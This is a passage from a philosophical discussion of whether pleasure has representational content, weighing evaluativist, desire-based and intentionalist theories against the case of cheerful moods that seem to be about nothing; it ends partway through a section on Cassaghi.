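Evaluativism has a similar problem. Bain (2017) points out in *Why Take Painkillers?* that a mental state does not usually share the properties of what it represents. When someone looks at a red cube, her experience is neither red nor cubical. It is therefore unclear why an experience that represents something as good should itself feel good.

Critics usually raise this objection about pain. They say that if unpleasant pain were only a message about the body, taking a painkiller would be like shooting the messenger. Michael Brady and Hilla Jacobson add that a person can correctly believe that she is seriously ill and that this is bad for her, without the belief itself making her situation worse. Similarly, a woman may read in a medical report that her body is in excellent condition and feel nothing.

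A theory of pleasure has to explain both why pleasure feels good and why it is good for the person who has it. Discussions of pain concentrate on why it is bad for people. *Making sense of unpleasantness* also asks how people know that their pains are bad, and suggests that when they introspect, they direct their distress at the pain itself. But to decide whether pleasure needs content, we first have to know whether content can explain why pleasure feels good.

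The natural reply is that only some ways of representing goodness feel good. In Carruthers's example, a trainee doctor and an expert look at the same terrible injury. Both judge it bad, but only the trainee finds the sight unpleasant, because only the trainee also represents its badness non-conceptually. Mitchell (2019) grants in *Can Evaluativism about Unpleasant Pains meet the Normative Condition?* that evaluativists can explain why merely thinking that one's body is in a bad state does not feel bad.

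This explains why a medical report need not be pleasant, but not why a non-conceptual representation of goodness should be. Impressions of number are also non-conceptual, and they do not feel good or bad. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers describes unconscious pleasures, such as signals that parts of the brain receive from the gut about sugar and fat. Nobody feels these, so they are not pleasures in the sense used here. If they represent value just as felt pleasures do, representing value is not enough to make something feel good. Carruthers has to add that the representation is conscious, and an opponent can ask why a conscious representation of value feels good.

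Bain compares pleasure to emotions such as grief, in which a death strikes someone as terrible. He thinks that being struck this way is itself bad for her. Joy seems similar, since it is good when something strikes us as wonderful. The comparison makes it more plausible that representing value and feeling good go together. But grief and joy already feel bad and good, so a critic will want the same explanation for them.

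Martínez denies that there is anything more to explain about why pain is bad. According to Bain, he thinks pain is bad only because of its effects, since it disrupts a person's plans and displaces other goals. Bain replies that pleasures can do this too, and are not bad for that reason. Bain also considers whether unpleasantness is bad because people want not to feel it. The corresponding claim about pleasure is that feeling good is good for a person because she wants to feel good. But then someone without that desire would get nothing of value from pleasure, however wonderful it felt. Bain finds the claim about pain unappealing, and the claim about pleasure is hardly more attractive. Even if it were true, it would explain only why pleasure is worth having.

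An intentionalist could reply that the messenger objection sets too high a standard, since nobody can explain why representing blue feels the way it does either, and many philosophers still accept intentionalism about colour. But the blueness of the sky seems to belong to the sky and not to the experience of seeing it, whereas when someone lies in a warm bath, her experience itself seems to feel good. Evaluativists have to say that this is an illusion, or that the experience feels good because it represents something else as good. The objection is a real difficulty for them, though it does not refute their view.

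### Why intentionalists cannot fall back on desire

If content alone does not explain why pleasure feels good or why people seek it, an intentionalist might add desire to the account. On this view, a bather's sensation of warmth feels the way it does because of what it represents, and it is pleasant because the bather wants it. Kinakin (2026) argues in *Why representationalists can't be desire theorists (and vice versa)* that this combination is inconsistent.

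Kinakin's argument starts from the claim that experience is *transparent*. If someone eating ice cream with honey tries to attend to her experience of the honey's sweetness, Kinakin says, she will only attend more closely to the sweetness of the honey. He thinks intentionalists are committed to this, because if people could attend directly to how an experience feels, they could separate the feel from the content. But desire theories, he argues, are plausible only if the person is directly aware of the experience she wants. On such a theory, she enjoys the ice cream because she is aware of getting the sensation she desires. If experience is transparent, she cannot have this awareness.

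She might merely believe that she is having the sensation she wants. Kinakin replies that it is implausible that the pleasantness of ice cream consists in such a belief. He is probably right, but not every desire theorist needs the belief or the direct awareness. Heathwood's definition requires only that she has the sensation and wants it. Heathwood would still have to explain how she can want a particular sensation that she cannot attend to. The argument therefore raises a problem for the combination but does not show that every version of it is inconsistent.

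In a second paper, *Why Intentionalists Can't Take Painkillers*, Kinakin argues that transparency also rules out contents that are about themselves. If so, intentionalists cannot accept the command "More of me!" Barlassina and Khan Hayward could reply that transparency limits what people can attend to, but a command might refer to an experience that no one is attending to. This answers the argument as stated. But they also think that the command determines how the experience feels, and someone who attends to a pleasant cup of coffee seems to find only that the coffee tastes good, which fits evaluativism better.

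Evaluativists have a different problem, which is explaining why people sometimes try to change or prolong an experience rather than change the world. Someone who takes a painkiller wants to change how she feels, and may do nothing about the injury. This is less obvious with pleasure, because the usual way to prolong the taste of coffee is to drink more coffee. But a person who takes a drug to feel wonderful is also seeking an experience. If her pleasure only represents something else as good, evaluativists still have to explain why she wants the pleasure itself. Bain appeals to a desire about how one feels, but Kinakin thinks intentionalists cannot give that kind of explanation.

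### One content or several

Carruthers thinks that positive valence represents adaptive value in every pleasure, and Barlassina and Khan Hayward think it is always the command "More of me!" Both theories therefore assume that valence has the same content in the pleasure of a warm bath as in pride. Walicki (2026) challenges this assumption in *Pleasantness of a Different Kind*, a research project linked to an undergraduate award at Temple University. Walicki answers three arguments for the assumption, then argues from the literature on complex emotions that there are different kinds of valence.

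Barlassina and Khan Hayward give three reasons to think that pleasantness always feels the same. Pleasant experiences of different kinds have the same neural basis. People choose between such experiences by comparing how pleasant they will be. And when people describe how an orgasm differs from a taste of wine, they mention only things like location and sensory quality.

None of these arguments settles the matter. A shared neural basis might reflect a common process that works on different contents. Comparison does not require a shared content. Carruthers himself thinks that positive and negative valence are two types of representation, processed in largely separate networks, and that people can still weigh one against the other. The argument from description is weak because people may lack words for differences they can feel.

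Some psychologists distinguish kinds of valence. Shuman, Sander and Scherer (2013), in *Levels of Valence*, describe a theory of emotion in which a person appraises a situation separately for its pleasantness, its effect on her goals, her power over it, its fit with her view of herself and its moral goodness. This would help explain mixed feelings, such as enjoying a joke that one thinks is cruel. But these appraisals might be different causes of one positive feeling, and showing that they are different ways of feeling good requires a further argument.

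An intentionalist could accept several kinds of valence and give each its own content, but would then have to say what makes them all pleasant, which is the heterogeneity problem again. The intentionalist might also have to say that some pleasures need an object and others don't. If the good feeling in pride represents something one has done as admirable, it cannot occur without representing an action. The good feeling of drowsy warmth might represent only that things are good.

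## Cheerful moods that seem to be about nothing

Pride is about something a person has done, and gladness at a letter is about the letter, but it is harder to say what cheerfulness is about. A woman can be cheerful all morning while she dresses, catches a bus and does her shopping, without seeming to be cheerful about any of these things. Critics of attitude theories and critics of intentionalism have both based arguments on such moods.

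### The objection from cheerfulness

Buscicchi and van der Deijl use cheerfulness, by which they mean any pleasant mood, against attitude theories of pleasure. In slightly simplified wording, their premises are:

1. If an attitude theory is true, every pleasure is pleasant because of an attitude towards its object.
2. Cheerful moods are pleasant, but they need not involve attitudes towards objects.

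They conclude that no attitude theory is true.

Buscicchi and van der Deijl's example for premise 2 is Emily's Saturday-morning cheerfulness. An attitude theorist might say that Emily simply enjoys more things than she did on Friday. For example, a bath might please her more, though the water is no hotter. Buscicchi and van der Deijl accept that this may happen, but they think her mood would be pleasant even if it brought no pleasant sensations. They also accept that cheerful people often find particular things delightful, such as a chat with a colleague. Premise 2 requires only that someone could be cheerful without finding any particular thing delightful.

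Attitude theorists claim to say what pleasure is, so they can't treat cheerfulness as an exception. If one kind of pleasure involves no attitude, their claim is false. Cheerfulness isn't a rare or marginal kind of pleasure either. Buscicchi and van der Deijl cite the Stanford Encyclopedia's remark that a person's usual mood and small departures from it together affect how her life feels more than intense episodes do.

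Someone might still doubt that a mood is itself a pleasant experience. If a mood consists of changes in how other experiences feel, the only pleasantness in Emily's cheerfulness is that of the light, the sheets and the thought of breakfast. Grzankowski and Textor (2022) argue in *Moods* that moods are dispositions and are not about anything, including their causes. If so, Emily's cheerfulness might be a readiness to enjoy things, which is not itself a pleasure, just as fragility is not itself a breakage. An attitude theorist could accept either view and look for objects only in her particular enjoyments. But Emily would probably say that she feels cheerful before she has found anything to enjoy. The attitude theorist would have to say that she is wrong, or that she is enjoying something she has not noticed.

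Premise 1 also needs care. On Heathwood's theory, the warmth of a shower can be a pleasure because the bather wants it, even if the warmth is about nothing. If cheerfulness is similar, Emily's mood could be about nothing and still be pleasant because of her attitude towards it. To refute this kind of theory, the objection has to show that she can be cheerful without having any attitude, even towards her own mood. Her answering "nothing" when someone asks what she is cheerful about does not show that.

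The same moods are a problem for intentionalists if, as Searle thought, some forms of elation, nervousness and anxiety have no intentionality. Kind notes that even Fred Dretske, a leading intentionalist, hedged his claim that all mental facts are representational with "plus or minus a bit", because he did not know what to say about a general feeling of depression.

Kind thinks that an argument like Searle's may well succeed, since a single mood without content would refute intentionalism. But she rests her own case on the claim that a mood's content and its feeling can vary separately. She imagines an elated woman walking through town. A shabby shop front looks less shabby, a quiet neighbour looks less menacing, and the smell of an overflowing dumpster doesn't bother her. If her mood is about whatever she comes across, its content changes every few steps, yet her elation may feel the same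 throughout. Conversely, a new father rocks his daughter to sleep and his elation deepens, although the girl seems no more wonderful to him than before.

The father is a better example than the woman. An intentionalist can say that her mood represents one thing throughout, perhaps just goodness, and that the shop front and the neighbour belong to her other experiences. The intentionalist has more trouble saying how the content of the father's elation changes when it deepens, but might suggest that the rest of the world now seems better to him. Kind answers that people can coherently report that a mood has grown stronger while the world seems the same, and that only someone committed to a theory would refuse to believe them. These reports are modest evidence, because a slight change in how everything seems would be easy to miss. They also leave open whether moods have objects. The father's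 elation might be about his daughter, or about the world, even if what it represents about them doesn't determine how good he feels.

### Moods about the whole world

The most common reply to the objection is that a cheerful mood is about everything. Cassaghi lists several versions. Robert Solomon, Peter Goldie and Tim Crane think that moods are about the world as a whole, and William Seager that they are about everything. Christine Tappolet and Uriah Kriegel speak of things in general. Mitchell, in *The intentionality and intelligibility of moods*, proposes that moods are about a person's total environment. Bordini (2017), in *Not in the Mood for Intentionalism*, calls this kind of reply the standard solution. He explains that a depressed person finds the whole world pointless, even if they don't find this or that particular thing pointless. Similarly, things in general seem good to Emily,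 even if she doesn't think that anything in her bedroom is especially good.

If her mood is about everything, that would explain why she says she is cheerful about nothing, since she could not single out any one thing as its object. Heathwood quotes Daniel Haybron's remark that if moods are about everything, this "phenomenologically is pretty much like having no object".

Kind points out that philosophers have meant two things by "everything". A bored woman may find her dinner dull, then a television programme, then a book, in which case her boredom has a series of objects. Or she may be bored with the world at large, whatever she is looking at. An attitude theorist could use either idea. Buscicchi and van der Deijl quote Andrew Moore's suggestion that apparently objectless euphoria might be directed at things in general, or at one's life in general. Emily would then take pleasure in how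 things are.

Tye, by contrast, looked for the object inside the person. On his 1995 account, a mood is a sensory response to the body's departure from its range of balanced states. Kind objects that when another driver makes her angry, she notices her flushed face and racing heart, but when she is irritable for days, she feels on edge and not quite herself without being aware of anything similar in her body. Tye's account also has difficulty explaining pleasure. Emily's low spirits on Friday were presumably a departure from balance too, so a departure alone cannot make Saturday's mood pleasant. Tye could add that the change is good for her body, or that the world seems good to her. In 2008 he did combine the body with the outside world, as Goldie had, and whether that succeeds depends partly on whether moods are about the world.

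If Emily's mood is about the world, one would expect her to be able to recognise the world as its object. But the philosopher Mauro Rossi, quoted by Buscicchi and van der Deijl, says that people in moods seem to have "very close to no clue" about what their moods are directed at. Buscicchi and van der Deijl add that Emily may have taken a new attitude to the world, but that moods often shift without any such change.

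A defender of the reply could ask Emily whether things in general seem good to her this morning. She would probably say yes, but she would also say yes if her mood were about nothing, because cheerful people tend to judge things favourably. So we could not tell from her answer whether the world is the object of her mood or just looks better because of it.

Gallegos (2023), in *Moods and situations*, mentions another difficulty, which Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni raised. The world as a whole is hardly ever wonderful or threatening, so moods about it would nearly always be inappropriate. Suppose Emily hears about an earthquake on the radio and judges that much of the world is in a terrible state. She may stay cheerful, perhaps a little guiltily. If her mood presented the world as good, she would be like someone looking at an optical illusion that she knows to be one, because the world would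 seem better to her than she believes it is. But she does not seem to need any such impression to stay cheerful.

The reply may also require too much of simple minds. A baby or a dog can be in good spirits, and Mendelovici, whom Buscicchi and van der Deijl quote, thinks that representing the world as a whole, or even an unspecified object, is too sophisticated a requirement for having a mood. This is a good objection to anyone who, like Feldman, requires the baby to believe something about the object of its pleasure. It is weaker against someone who thinks moods are more like perceptions, because a baby does not need an idea of the world to find whatever it meets agreeable, just as it does not need an idea of lighting for everything in the nursery to look dim. So the objection favours the view that a mood has a series of objects over the view that its one object is the whole world.

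There also seems to be a difference between being sad and being sad about the world. One man has spent the evening reading about wars and famines and is sad about the state of humanity. His neighbour woke up sad and cannot say why. If plain sadness were sadness about the world, the two men would be in the same kind of state. But the first man would cheer up if he learned that the reports were false, and the neighbour might not. Emily could even be cheerful while being sad about the world. Kind notes that a person can sensibly say, "My depression hasn't worsened since yesterday, but today everything seems blacker," which gives some support for separating mood from outlook.

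A defender could answer that the reader has thoughts about the world, while the neighbour's mood presents the world as bad without any thought. This would explain why good news does not help the neighbour, just as a line in an optical illusion still looks longer after someone has measured it. But a person looking at the illusion can say how the line looks to her, while the neighbour may deny that the world looks any particular way to him. The defender then has to explain why he is wrong. The dispute still depends on whether people in moods are aware of the world as good or bad, and neither side has strong evidence about that.

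### Attitudes towards attitudes and towards moods

Feldman and Heathwood have their own replies, which do not require Emily to have a view of the world. In a 2010 book on happiness, Feldman discussed a man who is generally depressed and seems to have no attitude towards anything. According to Buscicchi and van der Deijl, Feldman answers that the man does have such attitudes. He takes displeasure in ordinary things, such as being stuck in traffic, and in the fact that he takes so much displeasure in things. Similarly, Emily might be pleased with the light and the warm sheets, and pleased to be enjoying everything so much.

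People do have such attitudes, and they may explain why a good mood tends to sustain itself. But Emily can be pleased to be enjoying so many things only if she is enjoying them, or at least believes that she is. In the first moments after she wakes, she may not have found anything to enjoy. Feldman also cannot say that she is pleased only about being pleased, because the series of attitudes would then have no pleasure to start from. His answer works for someone who is cheerful because her day is full of small enjoyments, but Emily's mood seems to come before her enjoyments and to explain them.

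Heathwood gives two answers in defending a desire theory of happiness. He starts from a passage in the *Confessions* where Rousseau says he was happy when he got up, when he walked, when he saw Madame de Warens and when he left her, and that his happiness "was fixed on no particular object". Heathwood suggests that it was about whatever Rousseau was doing or thinking of at the time. This is a reasonable reading, since a man can read all day without reading the same book throughout, and still be reading something at every moment. But Heathwood's suggestion does not rule out a moment of happiness with no object, and some people say they have had such moments.

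He therefore offers an argument that this is impossible:

1. Happiness feels good.
2. Nobody can have an experience that feels good without having a favourable attitude towards something at that time.
3. If there is objectless happiness, someone could be happy without having a favourable attitude towards anything at that time.

Heathwood concludes that there is no objectless happiness. He supports premise 2 by imagining someone who says that her experience feels good but leaves her completely cold, as does everything else. He thinks this is incoherent.

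Premise 2 is plausible, but a felt-quality theorist can accept it and reject premise 3. Suppose that an experience that feels good always attracts the person who has it. Emily's happiness would then come with a favourable attitude, perhaps towards her own mood, without itself being about anything. Heathwood defends premise 3 by saying that mere feelings could occur without any attitude because they have no objects. But something without an object may still be unable to occur without something that has one. A hole in a sock, for example, is not about anything, yet it cannot exist without the sock. The argument shows at most that feeling good and liking something occur together. Heathwood needs the further claim that the liking explains why the experience feels good.

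That claim is part of his account of what people have in mind when they report objectless happiness. He suggests there is a general kind of mood that typically feels good and is about nothing. It feels good because the person in it wants to be in it and is aware that she is in it. So Emily's desire has an object, which is her mood, but her mood has none.

If Emily's mood is already pleasant apart from her desire, the desire is not what makes it pleasant, and the felt-quality theory is right about moods. Heathwood must therefore say that the mood is not pleasant apart from the desire. A massage without the pleasantness is fairly easy to describe as pressure and warmth. Cheerfulness without it might be a feeling of lightness and energy. A Twin Emily could have this feeling on the same Saturday and be indifferent to it. If her morning feels exactly like Emily's, it is hard to believe that only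 Emily's is pleasant, just as it was hard to believe that Twin Bob enjoyed his terrible day. If their mornings feel different because Emily's desire has a feel of its own, then how Emily's morning feels is at least part of what makes it pleasant.

A man might feel cheerful at a funeral and wish he didn't, even though the cheerfulness feels good. Heathwood can answer this apparent counterexample by saying that the man is drawn to the feeling for its own sake and unhappy about it because of where he is. This seems right, and it fits the felt-quality theory equally well.

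Heathwood's theory of happiness also requires him to say more about what moods are. He thinks that someone who enjoys the taste of a cracker gets pleasure but no happiness from it, because the object of her desire is only a sensation. If Emily's mood were a sensation, wanting it would not make her happy either. Heathwood therefore distinguishes moods from sensations. That is plausible, but on his view neither has an object, so he needs some other way to tell them apart.

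Even if Heathwood's reply succeeds, it defends only the attitude theory. He agrees that the mood itself is about nothing, so his reply doesn't help hedonic intentionalists such as Massin.

### Readiness, hidden objects and atmospheres

Some philosophers agree that moods are not about the world as a whole but still look for something that moods represent. Price (2006), in *Affect Without Object*, thinks Solomon and Goldie make moods too much like emotions. She describes Dannie, who wakes in the night in a panic and cannot say what she is afraid of. Dannie's panic is as general as an apprehensive mood, but it is an emotion, and it may make her want to run away or hide. Someone in an apprehensive mood is only on the lookout for danger. If that person felt that everything was threatening, we would expect them to want to flee or cower, at least a little.

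Price suggests that moods of this sort are states of vigilance. Fear helps people deal with a threat that has arisen, while apprehension prepares them for surroundings in which a threat is more likely than usual. Irritability prepares them for surroundings in which insults are more likely. In her example, Annie comes home irritable and slams down the telephone when a colleague calls about work. The content of Annie's mood is roughly that people are more likely than usual to treat her offensively in the near future.

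Price bases this on a general theory of content. A state has content if it comes from a mechanism whose function is to produce a certain response in certain conditions, and if it normally carries the information that those conditions hold. "Normally" refers to the past occasions that help explain why states of that kind still exist, and these occasions may be rare. Annie may also be irritable because she has drunk too much coffee, in which case her mood misleads her.

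Price discusses only angry and fearful moods, but one could extend her account to Emily's cheerfulness. Cheerfulness might prepare people for opportunities, so that on Saturday Emily is quicker to notice a chance for company and more willing to accept an invitation. Her mood's content would be roughly that good things are more likely than usual. The mood would then have content without being about any particular thing, just as someone can expect rain without having a particular shower in mind.

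It is less clear that Emily's pleasure would have this content. Price's standard for content is so low that even the signal that makes a person blink meets it. Price also ascribes the content to the state that triggers the mood, and leaves open which of the resulting changes are parts of the mood and which are its effects. Emily's good feeling might be one of these changes. A signal that good things are likely could produce a pleasant feeling that represents nothing, much as news of a party can make someone's heart beat faster. *‘Fearish’ Moods*, by another writer, uses some of Price's ideas to develop an account on which moods are not intentional at all.

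Rossi thinks that moods have objects that people cannot identify. Cassaghi explains that Rossi calls these objects *undetermined*. On Rossi's theory, a mood is a perceptual experience in which such an object seems to have a certain value, such as being offensive or joyful. His example of a negative mood is Ivan's anguish in *The Brothers Karamazov*, which Dostoevsky compares to the annoyance of having something out of place in view without noticing it. On this view, Emily perceives something as joyful but can't tell what it is. Buscicchi and van der Deijl add that, for Rossi, a mood becomes an emotion if the person discovers its object.

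The theory fits some cheerful moods very well. A woman may wake up with a sense that something good has happened and be puzzled for a moment before she remembers that her brother has written. But she feels there is something to remember, and Emily may not. Rossi could reply that the object of Emily's mood is harder to find, though he could say this about any mood, however aimless it seemed. If nobody can identify the object, he needs other evidence that it exists, perhaps from what makes the mood stop.

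The most recent proposal is that moods are about atmospheres. Niikawa and Fernandez Velasco (2026), in *Atmospheres and the Intentionality of Moods*, think that neither "everything" nor "nothing" adequately describes what moods are about. *Atmospheres, Environments, and Affects* gives as examples the joyful atmosphere of a lively party and the shady atmosphere of a run-down back alley. Fernandez Velasco and Niikawa (2025), in *What are atmospheres?*, argue that atmospheres are neither purely objective nor purely subjective. They explain atmospheres in terms of potentialities that a person and her surroundings have jointly. At a party, these presumably include potentialities for dancing and talking.

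One motive for the proposal is that some moods do seem to have a specific object. Niikawa, in *The Intentionality of Moods*, contrasts feeling anxious in a strained meeting with waking up anxious and having no idea what about. The anxiety in the meeting seems to be about the meeting, rather than about nothing or everything. It could be about the meeting's atmosphere, which belongs to the meeting as a whole and not to any one person or remark. Atmospheres might also explain why moods are so elusive. Niikawa and Fernandez Velasco find moods elusive in what they are about, how they feel, and how they relate to norms.

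In Emily's case, the atmosphere might be that of a quiet bedroom on a free morning. But she can stay cheerful on a crowded bus and in a dentist's waiting room, as Rousseau stayed happy in the woods and the garden. Perhaps her mood is about each atmosphere in turn, though it is then surprising that so many dreary places suit it. Or perhaps she helps to make each atmosphere cheerful, in which case the atmosphere cannot fully explain her mood, because her mood partly explains the atmosphere. People can also notice an atmosphere without sharing it, as a sad man does at a lively party. *Atmospheres, Environments, and Affects* argues that philosophers overgeneralise when they say that atmospheres always produce feelings in those who experience them. So being aware of a pleasant atmosphere is not enough for a pleasant mood, and a theory of pleasure needs to explain what must be added, whether a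 liking or a way of feeling.

### Reasons for being cheerful

Gallegos proposes a less unusual object, the person's present situation. He thinks a mood is an interpretation of that situation and changes with her sense of how things are going. Emily has woken up rested and has the day to herself. This situation is narrow enough for her to recognise, but broad enough that she might not think to mention it when asked what she is cheerful about.

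Gallegos argues against the view that moods have no object, partly on the grounds that people ask for and give reasons for moods. Someone may tell a gloomy friend that he has nothing to be gloomy about, and the friend may answer that his work is going badly. Gallegos argues that if moods were about nothing, there would be no objective standard for whether a mood was appropriate, and people would probably not talk this way so often. He also points to cognitive therapy, which uses reasoning to change moods, and to a study in which people were willing to rate how justified their moods were. He admits that this evidence is indirect. Thoughts could help cause a mood that has no object, and people who experience their moods as having objects could be wrong. In *The intentionality and intelligibility of moods*, Mitchell makes the similar but more limited claim that people experience some of their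 moods as intelligible responses to how the world seems.

Some of this talk is about causes. "I slept well" can explain why someone is cheerful, but it does not justify the cheerfulness. A better test is what people say when they discover a mistake. If the brother's letter turned out to be a forgery, his sister would say that there had been nothing to be glad about. Suppose Emily discovers that it is really Friday and she is late for work. Her good mood may vanish, but a toothache could have ended it too, so this does not show that it was about having the day free. We need to know how she regards her earlier cheerfulness. If she thinks it was a mistake, because she had no free day to be cheerful about, then it had an object after all and Gallegos has described it well. If she thinks only that it was nice while it lasted, there is no sign that it was about the day.

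People could probably give either answer on different mornings. Gallegos can accept this, since he is describing how people typically experience their moods. It is a bigger problem for a hedonic intentionalist, because a single cheerful mood with no object would refute the view that every pleasure has one. Such a mood would not show that a pleasure can lack content, though, since Emily's mood might still represent a bare property, as Mendelovici thinks.

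## Content without an object

Intentionalists have usually dealt with moods like Emily's by looking for something the moods are about. Mendelovici thinks that some moods are about nothing, and that intentionalists can accept this because a mood that represents a bare property still has content.

### From a scary dog to plain fear

Mendelovici starts with colour. When someone looks at a blue sea, all the blueness seems to belong to the sea, and Mendelovici thinks this is the best reason to be an intentionalist about colour.

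In *Pure Intentionalism About Moods and Emotions*, Mendelovici (2013) argues that when we feel an emotion about something, we experience that thing as having a certain quality. Someone who is afraid of a dog experiences it as scary, much as she experiences it as brown, and all the scariness seems to belong to the dog. Mendelovici supports this by comparing two cases. A woman sees a dog and a raccoon and is afraid of the dog. Another time she sees the same animals and is just as afraid, but of the raccoon. Her heart may race in the same way both times, yet the two experiences feel different, so fear can't just be an awareness of one's own body. Someone might object that only her attention has changed, since people watch what frightens them. Mendelovici grants that attention probably shifts too, but she thinks it is obvious on reflection that the fear attaches to the animal.

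Mendelovici calls scariness, joyfulness and the like *affective properties*. She leaves open what they are in her shorter paper, but in the longer one she argues that they are basic properties that nothing actually has. A scary dog and a scary economy share no simple physical feature that could be their scariness, and fear does not present the dog as merely having the power to upset people. She compares emotions to a highlighter. Readers highlight the lines that matter to them, although importance is not an objective property of those lines. Similarly, fear marks a dog as scary, which is false but useful if the dog is likely to bite.

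On Mendelovici's view, an undirected mood represents a property without attributing it to anything. Delight at a friend's visit represents the visit as wonderful, while Emily's elation represents only wonderfulness. Mendelovici calls such a property *unbound*, but thinks colours are rarely or never unbound in experience.

This proposal explains why being sad differs from being sad about the world, since both states represent the same property but only the second attributes it to anything. It also explains how happiness about a coming holiday can spread beyond the holiday. Mendelovici thinks the person then has both an emotion about the holiday and a mood that feels like that emotion.

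Mendelovici can also use this proposal to answer Kind's example of the father whose elation deepens as he rocks his daughter. His mood could come to represent a different property even though neither the girl nor the world seems any better to him. Mendelovici compares this to thinking of a cat and then of an octopus. Kind finds it implausible that the father goes from representing happiness to representing strong happiness. But the father notices a change in how he feels, and Mendelovici can say that this is the change in what his mood represents.

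### Whether anything can represent a bare property

Some philosophers think that all representation is of whole states of affairs, as it is in belief. Mendelovici disagrees, arguing that a person can think of a cat without thinking anything about it, and can love her mother without loving any proposition.

The example of love does not help much, because the mother is its object. Bordini reports that in an unpublished manuscript Kriegel calls representation of a bare property, without an object, "proprietal" and questions whether the idea is intelligible and whether human minds are capable of it. Philosophers who allow representation without propositions usually mean representation of objects, but on Mendelovici's view moods represent neither objects nor propositions.

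Kind raises a similar difficulty. She suggests that representing unbound scariness might mean representing that there is scariness around, but this would attribute scariness to something unidentified. Mendelovici replies that she means something simpler. When the idea of a cat crosses someone's mind, that person represents the same feature they attribute to Whiskers when they think he is a cat, but without attributing it to anything. Many philosophers also think the mind builds thoughts out of parts, as speakers build sentences out of words. If so, it is natural to expect that a part could sometimes occur on its own.

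This answers the doubt about intelligibility well, because the word "wonderful" on an otherwise blank page still means something even though it describes nothing. The answer is weaker against the doubt about human minds, because thinking of a cat involves a concept, and experiences may not work like concepts. Mendelovici's only perceptual example is the grey that people see with their eyes closed, which the philosopher Mark Johnston calls "brain-gray". She admits that this grey may seem to fill a region of space, in which case it is not unbound.

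Thinking of wonderfulness does not make anyone elated. Mendelovici can explain this by giving the thought and the mood different contents. She suggests that the concept of scariness may represent a power to frighten people, while fear represents a basic property that she thinks nobody can genuinely represent in thought. Her view is then consistent, but her best example of unbound representation comes from thought, which cannot represent the properties she thinks moods represent.

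Even if Emily's mood represents wonderfulness, it is clearer to say that her elation has no object than that wonderfulness is its object. She is not elated about wonderfulness, as a philosopher who had just worked out what it was might be. *Why Would Moods Be Intentional?* (2025) does list unbound properties, along with the world and Rossi's undetermined objects, as candidates for the intentional object of a mood, and Mendelovici grants that a mood is in a sense directed at its content. If that sense were enough, hedonic intentionalists could welcome her account, because wonderfulness is distinct from Emily's elation.

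Kriegel's own theory reverses Mendelovici's by giving euphoria an object but leaving the wonderfulness out of its content. In *Moods and the Salience of Subjectivity*, Giustina reports that Kriegel thinks euphoria is about things in general, and that the wonderfulness lies in how it represents them rather than in what it represents. Kriegel compares this to belief. Someone who believes that there is milk in the fridge takes this to be true, but the content of her belief concerns only the milk and the fridge. The theory avoids bare properties, but brings back the difficulty of whether Emily's mood is about things in general.

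### From emotions to moods

Even if a mood could represent a bare property, we would need some reason to think that it does. Mendelovici admits that moods do not provide this reason themselves, because the quality of an undirected mood does not seem to belong to anything. She therefore argues indirectly, from emotions:

1. The affective qualities of moods are also present in the corresponding emotions.
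2. The affective qualities of emotions are properties that the emotions represent.

She concludes that the affective qualities of moods are represented properties too. She supports premise 1 by pointing out that a mood and the corresponding emotion feel alike, and that moods often lead to such emotions. For example, an irritable man soon becomes irritated with someone. Premise 2 rests on cases such as the scary dog.

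Bordini considers Mendelovici's proposal the best account of moods that intentionalists have, but he thinks that nothing supports it. His objection has three steps:

1. The case for intentionalism about emotions is that their qualities seem to belong to the objects of the emotions.
2. In undirected moods, these qualities do not seem to belong to any object, or to any place in the body or the surroundings. They seem to belong to the experience itself.
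3. So the case for intentionalism about emotions does not extend to undirected moods.

Bordini then objects that premise 2 of Mendelovici's argument is ambiguous. It may mean only that emotions represent affective qualities when those qualities occur in emotions. On that reading, her conclusion does not follow, because the same property can behave differently in different settings. For instance, being tall helps people score points in basketball but may not help them in table tennis.

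Alternatively, the premise may mean that affective qualities are always, by nature, represented properties. The conclusion then follows, but emotions alone cannot establish the premise. Bordini borrows an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Someone concludes that oak trees lose their leaves in winter, then discovers that all the oaks in her sample grew on the north sides of hills. Her evidence might support a conclusion only about oaks that grow there. Similarly, a fair sample of affective qualities has to include moods, where the qualities do not seem to be represented.

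Mendelovici could reply that if the scariness in fear is identical to a represented property, it must be one wherever it occurs, just as water is H2O wherever it is found. Mendelovici also claims that only represented properties can qualify represented objects in the way that scariness qualifies a feared dog.

But a quality that seems to belong to the dog might really be a feature of the experience. On a view Mendelovici mentions, which Sydney Shoemaker calls *literal projectivism*, people mistakenly attribute properties of their own mental states to the things they perceive. The scariness would be a felt quality of the woman's fear, and she would be wrongly attributing that quality to the dog. When her fear has no object, she makes no such mistake, so the quality seems to belong to her experience, as it does. This explains why moods and emotions feel alike and why only emotions seem directed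 at objects. Mendelovici advises intentionalists to reject literal projectivism because the properties it requires look like felt qualities that are not represented. That gives someone who is undecided about whether such qualities exist no reason to reject the view. So Bordini is right that the likeness between moods and emotions does not show that moods have content.

Mendelovici's best reply is to deny the second step of Bordini's objection. She says the qualities of undirected moods do not seem to belong to anything, not even to the experience. Introspection would then be neutral, because an unattached quality could be either a raw feeling or an unbound property. Bordini answers that neutral evidence about moods does not support Mendelovici's view. He also thinks that if Emily's experience presented a free-floating property, it would seem to present her with something other than the experience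 itself, so it would not feel undirected.

This point has some merit. Someone who has had the idea of a cat can say that she was thinking of cats, even if she thought nothing in particular about them, but Emily would be unlikely to say that wonderfulness had crossed her mind. Cassaghi similarly argues that someone who sees an unfamiliar shade of red can still report seeing something, so people whose moods represent properties should be able to report that some property is present. Mendelovici could answer that they do, since Emily can say that she feels joy and need not recognise joyfulness as a property to represent it. But people would also say that they feel joy if joy were only a felt quality.

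Giustina offers evidence that moods seem to belong to the person or her experience. When a light gets brighter, the light becomes more prominent, but when someone's elation grows, she becomes more aware of herself and her inner state. This often seems true, although elation can also make people less aware of themselves. The evidence supports Bordini's description of moods, but it doesn't show that they lack content. As Giustina notes, a mood might represent the person or her experience, in which case it would have an inner object. She also thinks that calling a mood a felt quality doesn't explain why people in moods are so aware of themselves. Some philosophers think that seeing an apple involves felt qualities too, yet the apple is prominent in that experience.

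### Moods that nobody feels

The objection from moods depends on the assumption that moods feel like something. Cassaghi accepts that undirected moods have no content, but denies that they feel like anything. He argues that this follows if every state that feels like something has content.

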